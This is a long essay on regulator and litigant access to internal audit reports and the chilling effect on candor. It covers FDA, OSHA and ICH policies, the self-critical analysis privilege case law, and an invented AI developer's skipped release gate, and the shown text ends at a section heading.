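# Regulator access to internal audit reports and the candor of self-assessment

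## What internal audits are and who might read them

An internal audit is a check of a company's controls by people who are independent of the work they check and report the result to senior management or the board. A control is whatever the company relies on to prevent a bad outcome, such as a second signature on large payments, a temperature log in a drug factory, or a rule that nobody uses a new AI model until a committee has approved it. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as now standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

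In a good internal audit report, people with access to almost everything in a company describe where it is failing. Regulators have an interest in seeing that, but the worry is that auditors who expect an inspector to read their report will write less candidly, so the inspector will learn little and the company's own board will learn less than before. Regulators, legislators and courts can leave the reports unread, let companies withhold them under a legal privilege, read them like any other record, or read them under rules that limit how the contents are used. These policies can change, as when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), after leaving internal audits unread for decades, ended that policy for medical devices in February 2026.

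The term "internal audit" has two meanings. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that people in corporate governance use it for a particular team, separate from management, that reports to the board on whether the company manages its risks properly. Elsewhere it means any audit that insiders carry out. The difference matters less for the question of outside readers, because in both cases employees examine their colleagues' work and write down what is wrong with it.

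### From the plan to the board

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's worldwide association, sets the profession's rules in its *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since 9 January 2025. For example, suppose an AI developer has a safety framework, a document that commits it to certain precautions with dangerous models. One of these precautions is a release gate. Before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses a new model above a certain level of capability, a safety team must finish testing it for dangerous capabilities and a committee must sign off in writing.

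In the procedure that Gomez and colleagues set out, auditors plan their work by listing the company's risks, scoring each for likelihood and impact, and identifying the controls meant to keep each risk from causing harm. The chief audit executive, who heads the team, turns this into a schedule, typically for the next twelve months, and the board approves it. Before each audit, the team discusses objectives and scope with the managers of the area. Guidance in the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), a concordance of the old and new Standards, says this conversation should also establish who will receive the final report. Auditors therefore begin testing with an expectation, which may be wrong, of who will read their findings.

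Next they test the control, checking both whether the gate would work if everybody followed the procedure and whether everybody does follow it. At the invented developer, the written procedure is fine. The auditors then use the access logs to list the five new models that staff used in the past year, and look for a sign-off for each. They find four. The committee never signed off on the fifth, an unreleased model that a research group had opened to about 300 engineers as a coding assistant 19 days before the safety team finished its tests. Two engineers tell the auditors in interviews that the head of research knew about the gate and had decided that it applied only to models for customers.

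The IIA defines a finding as a gap between the conditions auditors observe and the criteria they measure against. The template in Gomez and colleagues has fields for a risk rating, the finding, its impact, a recommendation, management's response and the person responsible for the fix. In this case, the rating is high, and the finding is that 300 people used an untested model for 19 days without the required approval, and that the head of research knew. The auditors recommend that the access system refuse any model with no sign-off on file. Management agrees, and the head of infrastructure has until the end of the next quarter to make the change. The report goes to senior management and the board, and some months later the auditors check whether the fix is in place.

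Auditors should also state in the report how far the board should trust it. If they had the evidence they needed, they can offer "reasonable assurance". If the research group had refused to hand over its logs, the auditors could offer only "limited assurance" and would have to explain why.

### Four things that go by the name of "the audit"

Arguments about access quickly go wrong when people use "the audit" to mean the report, the raw records, the corrective actions and the proof that an audit took place. The audit report contains the auditors' findings. The raw records are the access logs, committee minutes and dated test results that the auditors drew on, most of which existed before the audit. The corrective actions are the changes that follow, here a new rule in the access system with an owner and a deadline. Proof that an audit took place can be just a signed, dated certificate that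 includes none of the findings.

The profession also has separately numbered Standards for documentation, action plans, the final report and checking that fixes happen, according to a course outline from ACPEN, a training provider for accountants.

A regulator that declines to read audit reports may still demand all the other records. In the invented case, an inspector with the access logs and the minutes could discover the skipped gate without the report, given enough time and a reason to look. The report would save the inspector the search and show that the company knew, and from what date, which is often the more damaging fact. The interviews are harder to classify. What the two engineers told the auditors about the head of research is raw material, but it exists only because of the audit. If outside readers make anyone more careful, interviewees would probably be the first.

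### The readers and their powers

Management and the board are the intended readers, and they have the most formal power to act. They can fix the gate, withdraw the model or dismiss the head of research. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one such power at OpenAI. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the company's nonprofit parent can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

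Executives can easily keep a board uninformed. Part-time directors depend on what executives choose to tell them, which Schuett observes may be what executives think the board wants to hear. An internal audit team is meant to give the board another source of information, which is why the profession calls it the board's "eyes and ears". OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, complaining that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left. It is unclear whether an audit team would have changed any of this, and Schuett does not speculate, but the episode suggests that even a board with full formal powers may be unable to use them.

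Management is also the reader with the most direct power over the auditor, through pay, promotion and dismissal. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of leaving AI companies to do so. Koch writes as an advocate who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, but the general point doesn't depend on those firings, because the person who can end an auditor's career usually works in the same company.

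A regulator can fine the company, order it to stop, or refuse an approval, depending on the law it works under. It can also question the auditor. An auditor who wrote the finding down has fairly little to fear from being questioned, but the head of research has more to fear, particularly where the law holds individuals liable. Schuett expects people who could be personally liable for mistakes to be among those who resist auditors.

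Evaluators are outside bodies, governmental or private, that test AI models or review a developer's safety claims. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators usually cannot punish developers, but they can publish an unfavorable verdict or withhold a favorable one. Their verdicts may come to matter more, since Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors are becoming a key part of plans to rein in the most advanced AI.

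Private plaintiffs want the report as evidence. In a US lawsuit each side can generally demand the other's relevant papers, and a report on the skipped gate would help prove that the company knew of the danger before the harm occurred. Damages can exceed any fine, and the plaintiff's lawyers can question the auditor under oath about the report's wording. The press and the public have no legal powers, but their reaction can cost a company money. Schuett cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, about $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

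A report may pass from one of these readers to another. A plaintiff may obtain it from a regulator's file through a court order, or a journalist may obtain it through a records request. An auditor deciding how plainly to write about the head of research therefore has to consider the most hostile person who might plausibly get the report, who may not be the person who first asked for it.

### Candor and the chilling effect

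Candor here means how fully and plainly an internal report records the faults its authors found. The chilling effect is a loss of candor caused by the expectation that an outsider will read the report.

When people imagine regulator access making audit reports less candid, they mostly picture softer wording. The auditors at the invented developer could write that documentation of internal approvals "could be more consistent", which would be true but alarm nobody. They could also leave the awkward part out of the report and telephone the chair of the audit committee instead. Next year's directors would then not know about the problem, and nobody would have a written finding to follow up. Drafts are another risk because a reader can compare them with the final report and see what was removed. A company could delete its drafts on the day the report goes out and describe this as routine record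 management.

A company can also act earlier, by dropping the release gate from the plan or limiting the audit to models that customers use, so that the auditors never open the logs for the fifth model. Strictly speaking, candor does not suffer here, because the auditors write down everything they find. It still makes sense to count fewer audits and narrower scope as chilling, since the cause is the same and the loss may well be larger. They are also the hardest forms to detect. Anyone with two versions of a report can compare the wording, but a skipped audit produces no report.

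Audit reports can be softened even when no outsider reads them. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent of them on the organization chart. The profession evidently recognizes this pressure too. A readiness checklist from the IIA (2024) lists among the new requirements in the Standards that auditors show "professional courage" by communicating truthfully, and that the chief audit executive maintain an environment in which they feel supported when they do. A bland report is therefore weak evidence that outside readers have a chilling effect. Stronger evidence would show that reports were franker before outsiders could read them, or that they are franker in comparable settings where outsiders cannot.

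### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett proposes that companies building the most advanced AI models set up an internal audit team like those at banks. The team would check whether the company's model tests are reliable, whether its security is adequate, and whether it follows its own safety framework. Checking compliance matters because the framework may require the company to pause, and a pause is so costly that everyone involved has a motive to conclude it is unnecessary. Schuett also suggests making the team a contact point for whistleblowers, which is not one of internal audit's usual jobs. If developers did this, audit files would contain employees' accusations as well as auditors' findings, and deciding who may read them would become much more delicate.

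Gomez and colleagues divide the practical work into audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response), and of governance, meaning who decides what and on what information. Release gates belong under governance. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest, but they may not reflect what happens on the machines. An auditor who read only the committee's minutes would have missed the skipped gate, because the committee never discussed the fifth model. The skipped gate was found through the access logs.

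They also acknowledge that such evidence, including interviews, incident records and internal messages, shows how teams bypass or reinterpret controls under pressure, and would be "highly damaging if exposed". Yet auditors who cannot use it can judge only whether a control looks right on paper. Audits can also lag behind the industry. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, while major models are released roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks. The paper leans towards having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists as needed. Some outsiders would then see parts of the evidence from the start, though under contract to the company.

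It is hard to establish how much of this exists. Schuett found no sign of an internal audit team at any leading developer, but noted that public information might be incomplete. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. Outside bodies tested particular models, and others certified information security. These checks largely did not cover a company's internal use of unreleased models, which is the subject of the invented finding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, and an internal audit team is one way to comply.

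Only a little more is known in late 2026. "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed", the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, because companies need not publish much about it. Anthropic listed in November, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. But Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law, told Stokel-Walker of seeing no explicit mandate that decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model go to that board. Since internal audit is standard at listed companies, Anthropic may well have a team or be building one. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so such a team might never examine the checks a model must pass before release.

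## The case for leaving internal audits unread

FDA inspectors can demand most of a drug factory's production records, but for decades they have chosen not to ask for its internal audit reports. That policy is now set out in Compliance Policy Guide 130.300, a short set of instructions for FDA staff. The policy is a good way to judge the case for leaving audits unread because FDA wrote down its aim and exceptions and worked under them for a long time.

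### From 1978 to 2007

FDA announced the policy in 1978, in the preambles (published explanations) to two new regulations. The July regulation covered makers of medical devices, and the December one covered laboratories that test the safety of new products, often on animals, before people use them. Each laboratory study needed a quality assurance unit, a group that checks the study without taking part in it and reports to management. Its work is a form of internal audit. In *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), a proposal to revise the laboratory rule, FDA wrote that under the December preamble, investigators would not routinely inspect the unit's records, but would do so in for-cause inspections (visits prompted by a specific suspicion), under a warrant, or for litigation.

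About 800 people attended FDA briefings in Washington, Chicago and San Francisco in May 1979. They asked some 300 questions, including when FDA could read the unit's reports and whether a laboratory could throw them away. In FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979), officials answered that the reports were exempt from routine inspection "as a matter of administrative policy". FDA would seek a report through the courts if its subject came to litigation. No rule required laboratories to keep the reports, but officials advised them to ask a lawyer before destroying any.

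Another questioner asked whether a laboratory had to send the unit's findings to FDA when it applied for a product's approval. It did not. Brief lapses that the laboratory had promptly corrected belonged in the unit's own files, but the statement to FDA had to cover departures from the rules that lasted the whole study. Much of the later policy likewise lets a company keep its record of the problems it found and fixed but requires it to tell the regulator about those it did not fix.

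FDA had to defend the policy when it rewrote the device regulation in the 1990s. *Manufacturer's Internal QS Audit Reports Should Be Public Information*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, reported that the consumer group Public Citizen wanted audit reports open to FDA staff and the public. FDA rejected that idea in the preamble to the final regulation of 1996. It wrote that disclosing the reports "would be counterproductive to the intent of the quality system" and referred readers to the reasons given in July 1978. It also wrote the exemption into the regulation.

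The current guide dates from June 2007 and replaced a January 1996 version. FDA (2007) applies the policy to "any regulated entity" with a written quality assurance program and aims to encourage audits "that are candid and meaningful". The guide no longer covers medical devices, because FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), in force since February 2026, contain no exemption for internal audit reports. LeBlanc (2024) noted the missing exemption in *FDA inspections*, a post on a professional forum. In February 2026, FDA still listed the guide as final but told manufacturers in a banner to check the new device rule.

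Drug factories therefore remain under the guide. Laboratories have firmer protection because their regulation, FDA's *Inspection of a testing facility* (2002), exempts the quality assurance unit's findings from inspection outright. In 2016 FDA proposed to weaken that exemption by adding the word "routinely" and stating that it kept the authority to read all the unit's records when necessary. Under either wording, an inspector on an ordinary visit does not see the findings.

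### What inspectors leave alone and what they read

Suppose an inspector arrives at a tablet factory for a routine inspection, one that was scheduled and not prompted by suspicion, a month after the company's auditors finished their yearly check. Under the guide, the inspector will not read or copy the auditors' report or other records from the audit. The inspector may instead ask for written certification that the company carried out and documented its audits and took any required corrective action. Field staff are supposed to consult headquarters before asking for this certification.

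The wording of the certificate affects when a company can sign it. In 1996 device makers complained that some corrections take a long time, so a manager could not honestly certify that they were complete. FDA agreed, and for devices it changed the wording to say that corrective action "has been undertaken". The 2007 guide says "has been taken". A company halfway through replacing a faulty ventilation system could sign the device wording without hesitation, but perhaps not the wording in the guide.

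A certificate is useful because somebody has to sign it, even though it doesn't disclose what the auditors found. An executive who knows that nobody has acted on last year's findings must either admit it or lie to a federal agency in writing. Inspectors can also check some facts for themselves. In laboratories, FDA staff may see the dates of the quality assurance unit's inspections, which study and phase each one covered, and who carried it out.

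This is enough to expose some sham audit programs. Chapman (2023), in *Internal Audit Reports*, a post for a company that sells inspection data, searched for FDA inspectors' criticisms of drug companies' internal audit programs from 2012 to 2022. One company let department managers audit their own departments, and another could not show whether it had done its required annual audits. But the search found only 20 such criticisms, which could mean that most programs are sound or that inspectors who cannot read the reports seldom notice bad ones.

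The guide lists four situations in which FDA does read audit reports:

1. a for-cause inspection or investigation of a clinical trial's sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) or of its monitor;
2. litigation, which FDA takes broadly to include grand jury subpoenas, ordinary pretrial discovery and its own administrative actions;
3. an inspection under a warrant, where a statute gives access to the records;
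4. a search under a judge's warrant.

The first of these exceptions is narrower than summaries of the policy tend to suggest. It covers clinical trials, and the list of exceptions doesn't include for-cause inspections of tablet factories. But such an inspection isn't routine either, so a factory under suspicion would be unwise to rely on the guide. By 2016, FDA itself was describing the exception for laboratories simply as for-cause inspections.

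FDA's policy of leaving internal audits unread has never covered failure investigations. When a batch fails a test or a patient complains, the company has to find out why, and FDA can read what it writes. An audit looks for problems nobody has noticed yet, while a failure investigation starts from a known problem. The policy depends heavily on this distinction, because without it a company could keep any embarrassing inquiry from FDA by calling it an audit.

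### The drug factory's shredder

A drug company may not even need to keep an internal audit report once it has fixed the problem. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, which was still on the agency's website in September 2026, says a company may destroy the report after completing the corrective action if the audit was routine and the company has verified all the corrections. The manufacturing rules for finished drugs do not specifically require internal audits or records of them.

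The company must keep evidence of the correction. In FDA's example, an audit finds a problem with a mixing step and leads the company to change the mixing time. The new time has to appear in every affected procedure, including the master production record, which is the factory's official recipe. If the company investigated whether the problem had affected related batches, it must keep the record of that investigation too, and an inspector can read all of these documents.

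Without the audit report, the inspector sees mainly that a number changed. The report might have shown that the shift supervisor had known about the problem for a year, or that it was the fourth sign of poor training on the same line. Discarding the report also makes it harder for the company's own auditors to tell next year whether an old fault has come back.

A record that FDA inspectors cannot see does not count as proof that a company follows the manufacturing rules, so a company cannot rely on a favorable audit report that it withholds. Companies also cannot withhold a required record by filing it with human resources, which FDA has caught some of them doing.

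### The argument and its premises

Put together, the reasoning behind the policy has three premises:

1. Internal auditors find faults that inspectors would miss.
2. Auditors will record fewer faults, or record them less plainly, if inspectors read the reports.
3. Inspectors can learn what they need from other records.

If all three hold, reading the reports would gain the regulator little and would leave more faults unrepaired, because management cannot fix faults it has not been told about. This argument rests on the safety of the people taking the tablets and does not depend on sympathy for companies or a right to privacy.

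The first premise is empirical and probably the safest. In its 2016 proposal, FDA wrote that "competing priorities and limited resources" restrict the number of its inspections, so it looks to companies and laboratory managers to help ensure reliable data. Internal auditors work in the building, know which logbooks to distrust, and hear things informally from colleagues, whereas an inspector is there for only a few days.

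The second premise, also empirical, is the chilling effect. FDA based the policy on it, but the guide contains no evidence for it. Chapman says the worry was that auditors would be reluctant to report "dirty laundry", which is plausible but explains the belief without testing it. A drug company that doesn't want regulators reading its audits could also hold fewer of them without obviously breaking any rule, since the manufacturing rules don't specifically require them. A laboratory has less room to do this because its quality assurance unit must inspect studies anyway.

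The third premise is only partly empirical, because someone first has to decide what an inspector needs to know. Batch records, test results and failure investigations provide much of what an inspector needs to judge whether the factory makes its tablets properly today, but the audit report is much harder to replace if the aim is to find out how the company behaves when it gets bad news.

The first and third premises are also in some tension. If the other records showed everything important, inspectors would not be missing the faults that auditors find. The policy's defenders can answer that when auditors find a fault, the company corrects it, and the correction leaves a record that inspectors can read. I think this answer works for faults that the company fixes. But the policy is weakest when management ignores a danger that auditors found, because there is no record of a correction and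 inspectors have only the certificate to go on.

In a hypothetical case, auditors who expect no outside reader record 40 faults in a year, and management fixes 32 of them unprompted. Inspectors who read the report could make the company fix everything in it, but a fault nobody writes down stays unfixed. If the prospect of being read makes auditors withhold more than eight faults, a fifth of the total, fewer than 32 will be recorded and fixed, so FDA would get more repairs by leaving the report unread. In general, leaving reports unread leads to more repairs when the share of faults that auditors would withhold is larger than the share that management would leave unfixed.

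This is crude because it treats all faults as equal. The eight that management ignores may be the expensive ones, and the first that a nervous auditor would leave out. Still, it suggests that the policy works much better for diligent companies than for negligent ones. An inspector who hasn't read the reports may have trouble telling which kind of company this is, so FDA uses the certificate to ask.

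### Workplace safety and clinical trials

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a similar policy in July 2000. Its *Final Policy* (2000) on voluntary self-audits by employers covers only audits that no law, order or settlement requires. OSHA inspectors do not routinely ask for the reports when they begin an inspection, and they do not use them to decide where to look. Employers had feared that the reports would serve as a "road map" to their violations.

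An OSHA inspector must first have an independent basis for believing that a particular hazard exists, such as a fatal accident, and may then demand the parts of the report that concern it. This rule is easier to apply than FDA's distinction between routine and other visits, because an inspector who starts a visit without the report can still obtain it during that visit.

Unlike FDA's guide, OSHA's policy also rewards employers for finding hazards. OSHA does not cite an employer that finds a hazard through a self-audit, corrects it before any inspection or related accident, and has taken steps to keep it from recurring. If the repair is still under way when the inspector arrives, but the employer has acted promptly and protected workers in the meantime, OSHA will not use the report to show that the violation was willful. It will treat the audit as strong evidence of good faith, which can help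 reduce a penalty by up to 25%.

Many employers wanted a complete ban on using self-audits in enforcement. OSHA refused, and its reasons pose a problem for the third premise. To uphold a citation, OSHA has to show that the employer knew of the hazard, and for the heaviest penalties it sometimes has to show that the employer was indifferent to it. Other records may prove that a machine had no guard without proving that anybody in charge knew. OSHA also wanted the reports to help it work out how far a hazard extended and how to remove it.

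OSHA offers only slightly more evidence than FDA on the second premise. It noted that a substantial number of employers already audited themselves for their own benefit, and it expected a public promise to persuade others to start. The existing audits are weak evidence against a chilling effect, because OSHA inspectors rarely asked for the reports even before the formal promise, so those employers may already have felt fairly safe.

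The International Council for Harmonisation writes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies. In E6(R3), its guideline on good clinical practice in clinical trials, it tells regulators that they "should not routinely request the audit reports" of a trial's sponsor. They may seek a report case by case, when they have evidence or suspicion of serious noncompliance or during legal proceedings. Where local rules require it, the sponsor provides an audit certificate.

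ICH's stated reason is to preserve the "independence and value of the audit function". Independence is slightly different from candor, which is FDA's concern, though the two are close. If an auditor's reports routinely go to the government, colleagues may start to see the auditor as working for the government.

The ICH guideline also supports the third premise more than FDA's guide does. Under it, sponsors summarize important quality issues, and what they did about them, in the clinical trial report. Regulators can therefore learn of serious problems without reading the audit report, as long as the sponsor reports them honestly.

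Like the drug manufacturing rules, the ICH guideline leaves room for a company not to audit, since its provisions on audits begin "When performed". OSHA's policy covers only voluntary audits. The case for restraint looks strongest where audits are optional, because regulator access could most easily lead to fewer of them there. The case was weaker for device makers, who had to audit themselves whether or not FDA read the reports.

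FDA, OSHA and ICH all leave regulators some way to get the reports but ask them to give up browsing. That position is much easier to defend than the claim that audit reports are none of the government's business.

### A promise that binds nobody

FDA states in the guide that it "does not operate to bind FDA or the public". A company that shows the guide to an insistent inspector is appealing to agency practice and has no legal right to rely on it. Several commenters asked OSHA to make its policy a binding rule, but the agency declined, partly because it thought a rule giving legal rights to third parties would mostly produce lawsuits. An auditor might reasonably question how much protection such policies give.

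FDA's nonbinding assurances that it will not read internal audits probably protect candor more than their legal status suggests. A chilling effect depends on what auditors expect, and long practice can give them firm expectations. A binding rule would not have settled the matter permanently, since FDA removed the device exemption even though it was in a regulation. The more serious problem is that a report can outlast the policy in force when it was written. This makes FDA's permission to discard old reports more important than the agency may have intended, because nobody can read a discarded report after the policy changes.

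Litigation is a harder objection to answer. The guide does not protect audit reports from plaintiffs, and FDA expressly reserves the right to use them in court. Chapman warns drug companies that their reports may come out in litigation, and advises writing them to the same standard as reports that investigators may ask for. Chapman is concerned about shortcuts and careless language, but an auditor who follows the advice is already writing with an outsider in mind, so the policy loses some of its effect even before an inspection.

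If auditors fear plaintiffs' lawyers more than any other reader, FDA's policy of leaving audit reports unread does little to encourage candor, and letting inspectors read them would do little to reduce it. Defenders of the policy can reply that inspections are a normal part of running a drug factory, while most audit reports never reach a court. Somebody writing up gaps in a cleaning log is thinking about the next inspection, not a jury. That seems right for everyday findings, but it is less convincing for a fault that could injure patients, where a lawsuit is easy to imagine and a frank report matters most.

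FDA cannot solve this by improving the guide, because it can decide what its own inspectors read but not what a judge orders a company to give the opposing side in a lawsuit. Companies that want protection from such orders have had to ask courts and legislatures for it.

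## The case for a legal privilege for self-criticism

People who worry about the chilling effect tend to think regulatory restraint is not enough, because it doesn't stop plaintiffs from obtaining audit reports. They want courts or legislatures to recognize a self-critical analysis privilege, which would let an organization withhold confidential self-criticism from discovery, the exchange of documents between the two sides in a lawsuit. Judges enforce privileges, so in principle auditors could rely on this one more safely than on FDA's guide.

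In practice, companies can rely very little on a privilege for self-criticism. US courts have argued about it since 1970, and most now either reject it or find a reason not to apply it.

### The hospital committee

Frank Bredice, a patient of Doctors Hospital in Washington, died in December 1966. In the malpractice suit that followed, the plaintiff asked for the minutes and reports of any hospital committee that had discussed the death. A federal trial judge in Washington refused the request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), the decision that created the privilege for self-criticism.

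National accreditation standards required the hospital's doctors to meet at least monthly and go over deaths, complications and mistaken diagnoses. Everyone involved understood that the discussions were confidential. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticize a colleague's work if their remarks could turn up in a malpractice suit, that the meetings were useless without such criticism, and that patients would get worse care without the meetings. The plaintiff lost little, because what other doctors later thought of the treatment was not evidence of what had happened. The protection covered reviews of past treatment but not the records of the treatment itself, and a plaintiff could overcome it by showing an exceptional need.

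The judge heard one doctor testify but cited no example of a hospital where disclosure had stopped anyone from speaking. He also predicted that discovery would "result in terminating such deliberations", which seems unlikely, since the hospital needed the meetings to keep its accreditation. More plausibly, the doctors would have kept meeting but said less. That would still be a serious loss, and perhaps harder to notice, because the hospital would still have a full set of minutes even if they contained nothing useful.

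Other judges soon extended the privilege beyond medicine, and one applied it to a drug company's compliance audit. Amersham sold a contrast agent, which makes parts of the body show up on X-rays. After its competitor Bracco complained about Amersham's safety claims, Amersham hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to review its compliance with drug marketing rules. Bracco sued over the advertising and demanded the firm's report. Mark Olinsky described the 2006 decision in the New Jersey Law Journal (2007). Amersham said it would probably not commission another such review if opponents could use the results against it. Bracco replied that drug companies have to examine themselves anyway, to comply with regulations and stay in business.

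The magistrate judge sided with Amersham. Bracco could not get the analysis anywhere else, which favored disclosure, but it could get the underlying facts. The judge also drew an analogy with a federal rule of evidence that bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's repairs after an accident to prove negligence. That rule is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging repairs, and the judge thought companies should be similarly encouraged to look for problems that need fixing.

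*Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes a 2000 decision in which a federal judge in Illinois also let American Airlines withhold outside consultants' safety reports. The judge expected disclosure to leave the flow of internal safety information "somewhat curtailed", a much more modest prediction than the one in *Bredice*.

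### The leaking roller chock

The most influential list of conditions for the privilege comes from a case that a cruise company eventually lost. Kevin Dowling, first mate of the S.S. Independence, slipped on deck in December 1988 and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil from a defective roller chock, a fitting that keeps mooring lines from rubbing against the ship. He asked for about a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee. The company produced a few heavily redacted excerpts that mentioned the leak and claimed the privilege for the rest. The trial judge agreed, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent.

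The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Hawaii and several other western states, ordered a new trial in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Drawing on earlier cases and scholarship, it set out four conditions that anyone claiming the privilege would have to meet:

1. The information comes from a critical self-analysis by the party that wants to withhold it.
2. The public has a strong interest in keeping that type of information flowing.
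3. Discovery would curtail the flow.
4. The organization prepared the document expecting it to stay confidential, and has in fact kept it confidential.

The judges left open whether the privilege exists but held that it cannot cover voluntary, routine safety reviews from before an accident. They reasoned that companies carry out such reviews anyway to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for being unsafe. Carmakers had kept testing their cars even after an internal cost memorandum exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The judges found it "perverse" to assume that fear of litigation would spoil reviews meant to prevent litigation.

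Defenders of the privilege can answer that the carmakers' behavior shows that companies still carry out reviews, but not what reviewers write in them. A manufacturer may test as many cars as before while its engineers learn to keep awkward calculations out of memos. The company benefits if a review prevents an accident, but the employee who writes an embarrassing sentence may gain nothing and face a day of questioning by a plaintiff's lawyer. This is a good reply to the court's reasoning, but both are short of evidence.

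The Ninth Circuit also doubted that safety reviews are usually confidential, since there is little point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then keeping it secret. That objection has less force against audit reports, because a company can fix a weakness in its controls without circulating the report that identifies who ignored it, whereas it may need to warn the whole crew about a slippery deck.

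The judges' argument about what Dowling needed was probably stronger. Safety records could show whether the company knew about the leak, regarded it as dangerous, and sent anyone to repair it. Defenders of the privilege usually say that plaintiffs can learn such facts by questioning witnesses, because the privilege protects only the analysis. The trial judge had drawn that distinction. But the captain and the chief mate had already relied on an earlier ruling in the case to refuse to answer questions about who knew what about the roller chock. Employees can easily use a company's privilege for self-criticism to withhold facts as well.

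The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to accident investigations than to routine reviews, because the people writing them have a real lawsuit to worry about. In *Block Island Fishing, Inc.* (2018), a federal judge in Massachusetts did protect a company's internal review of a collision. FDA's policy is nearly the reverse of the Ninth Circuit's approach. FDA inspectors leave routine audits alone but read failure investigations, while a plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit can get the routine review and may have trouble getting parts of the investigation. A company that faces both inspectors and plaintiffs can therefore expect one or the other to read almost anything it writes about its own faults.

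### Tenure files and stopping points

In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, who taught at its business school. Tung complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) of race, sex and national-origin discrimination. The EEOC demanded her tenure file and those of five men who had fared better. The university withheld confidential letters and records of committee deliberations. It argued that scholars assess each other candidly only in confidence, and that the agency should have to convince a judge that it had a particular need for the material.

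A unanimous Supreme Court rejected a privilege for peer review files in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). Congress had extended discrimination law to universities in 1972 and given the EEOC access to relevant evidence. It had also made it a crime for the agency's staff to publicize that evidence before proceedings began. But it had not created a privilege for peer review, and the justices were reluctant to add one. They also saw no clear way to limit the privilege to universities, since publishers and law firms could make the same argument. And any "smoking gun" showing discrimination would probably be in the files the university wanted to withhold.

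The justices called the chilling effect speculative when they addressed the university's separate argument from academic freedom. Not every university kept peer reviews confidential, and some reviews would be disclosed even under the university's proposed test, so refusing the privilege would make any chilling effect only incrementally worse. They also thought the risk of disclosure might lead some reviewers to support their judgments with specific examples. An auditor could do the same. "The committee approved four of the five models" is easier to defend under questioning than "governance is weak", and more useful to the board.

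Defenders can fairly reply on Congress's role that the case concerned an agency with an explicit statutory right to evidence, while a private plaintiff relies on general discovery rules that leave much more to the judge. They can also dispute the point about increments, because a reviewer who expects one letter in fifty to be disclosed may write differently from one who expects them all to appear in court. They have more trouble explaining where the privilege would stop, because almost every organization criticizes itself at times and most can say that the public benefits. Confining the privilege to heavily regulated industries would help, but judges would then have to choose the industries.

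### Demands from the government

The privilege has been least successful against government agencies. TRW ran a credit reporting business that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating in 1971. By the fall of 1972 TRW expected a formal complaint, and it sent its own auditors to check whether its branch offices were obeying credit reporting law. The auditors recorded problems and suggested solutions, and branch managers replied with the corrections they planned. When the FTC later subpoenaed the company's documents, TRW handed over more than 30,000 pages but withheld 167 of these audit reports and responses.

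In *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington ordered TRW to produce its internal reports. The judges reasoned that the self-criticism privilege rests on the public interest, and that the public also has a strong interest in agencies investigating without delay. They added that Congress had given the FTC broad access to corporate documents and that courts should not override that choice. They left open whether a private plaintiff could have obtained the same reports.

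An FDA-regulated company in Maryland tried to get around this by relying on FDA's own guide. A federal grand jury investigating whether the company had broken food and drug law and lied to FDA demanded documents relating to an outside consultant's audits. The company replied that it had commissioned the audits because FDA had promised not to read such reports.

In *In re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1994), the judge ordered the company to produce its internal audit reports. FDA's guide allowed access to such reports during litigation, and the government pointed out that the guide created no rights for private parties. FDA supported the prosecutors. The judge called the possible effect on other companies' audits "an important concern", but one for Congress or the executive branch to address first. The judge was also unsympathetic to the company's surprise, since its lawyers could have asked FDA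 what the guide meant. The judge suggested that FDA revise the guide to address grand jury subpoenas, and the 2007 version mentions them.

After a July 1999 explosion at Kaiser Aluminum's alumina plant in Louisiana, mine safety officials sought documents from a committee that the company had set up in the late 1970s for routine review of the plant's pressure vessels. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the officials in *In re Kaiser Aluminum* (2000). Like the Ninth Circuit, it declined to decide whether the privilege should ever exist. It held only that the privilege did not apply when an agency sought documents from before an accident.

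Defenders can concede all of these cases and still want protection from plaintiffs. A privilege against plaintiffs would fill the gap that FDA's policy leaves. But the Ninth Circuit's conditions require a company to have kept the report confidential, which will be harder to show if the company has given it to an agency, even unwillingly.

### Recent decisions

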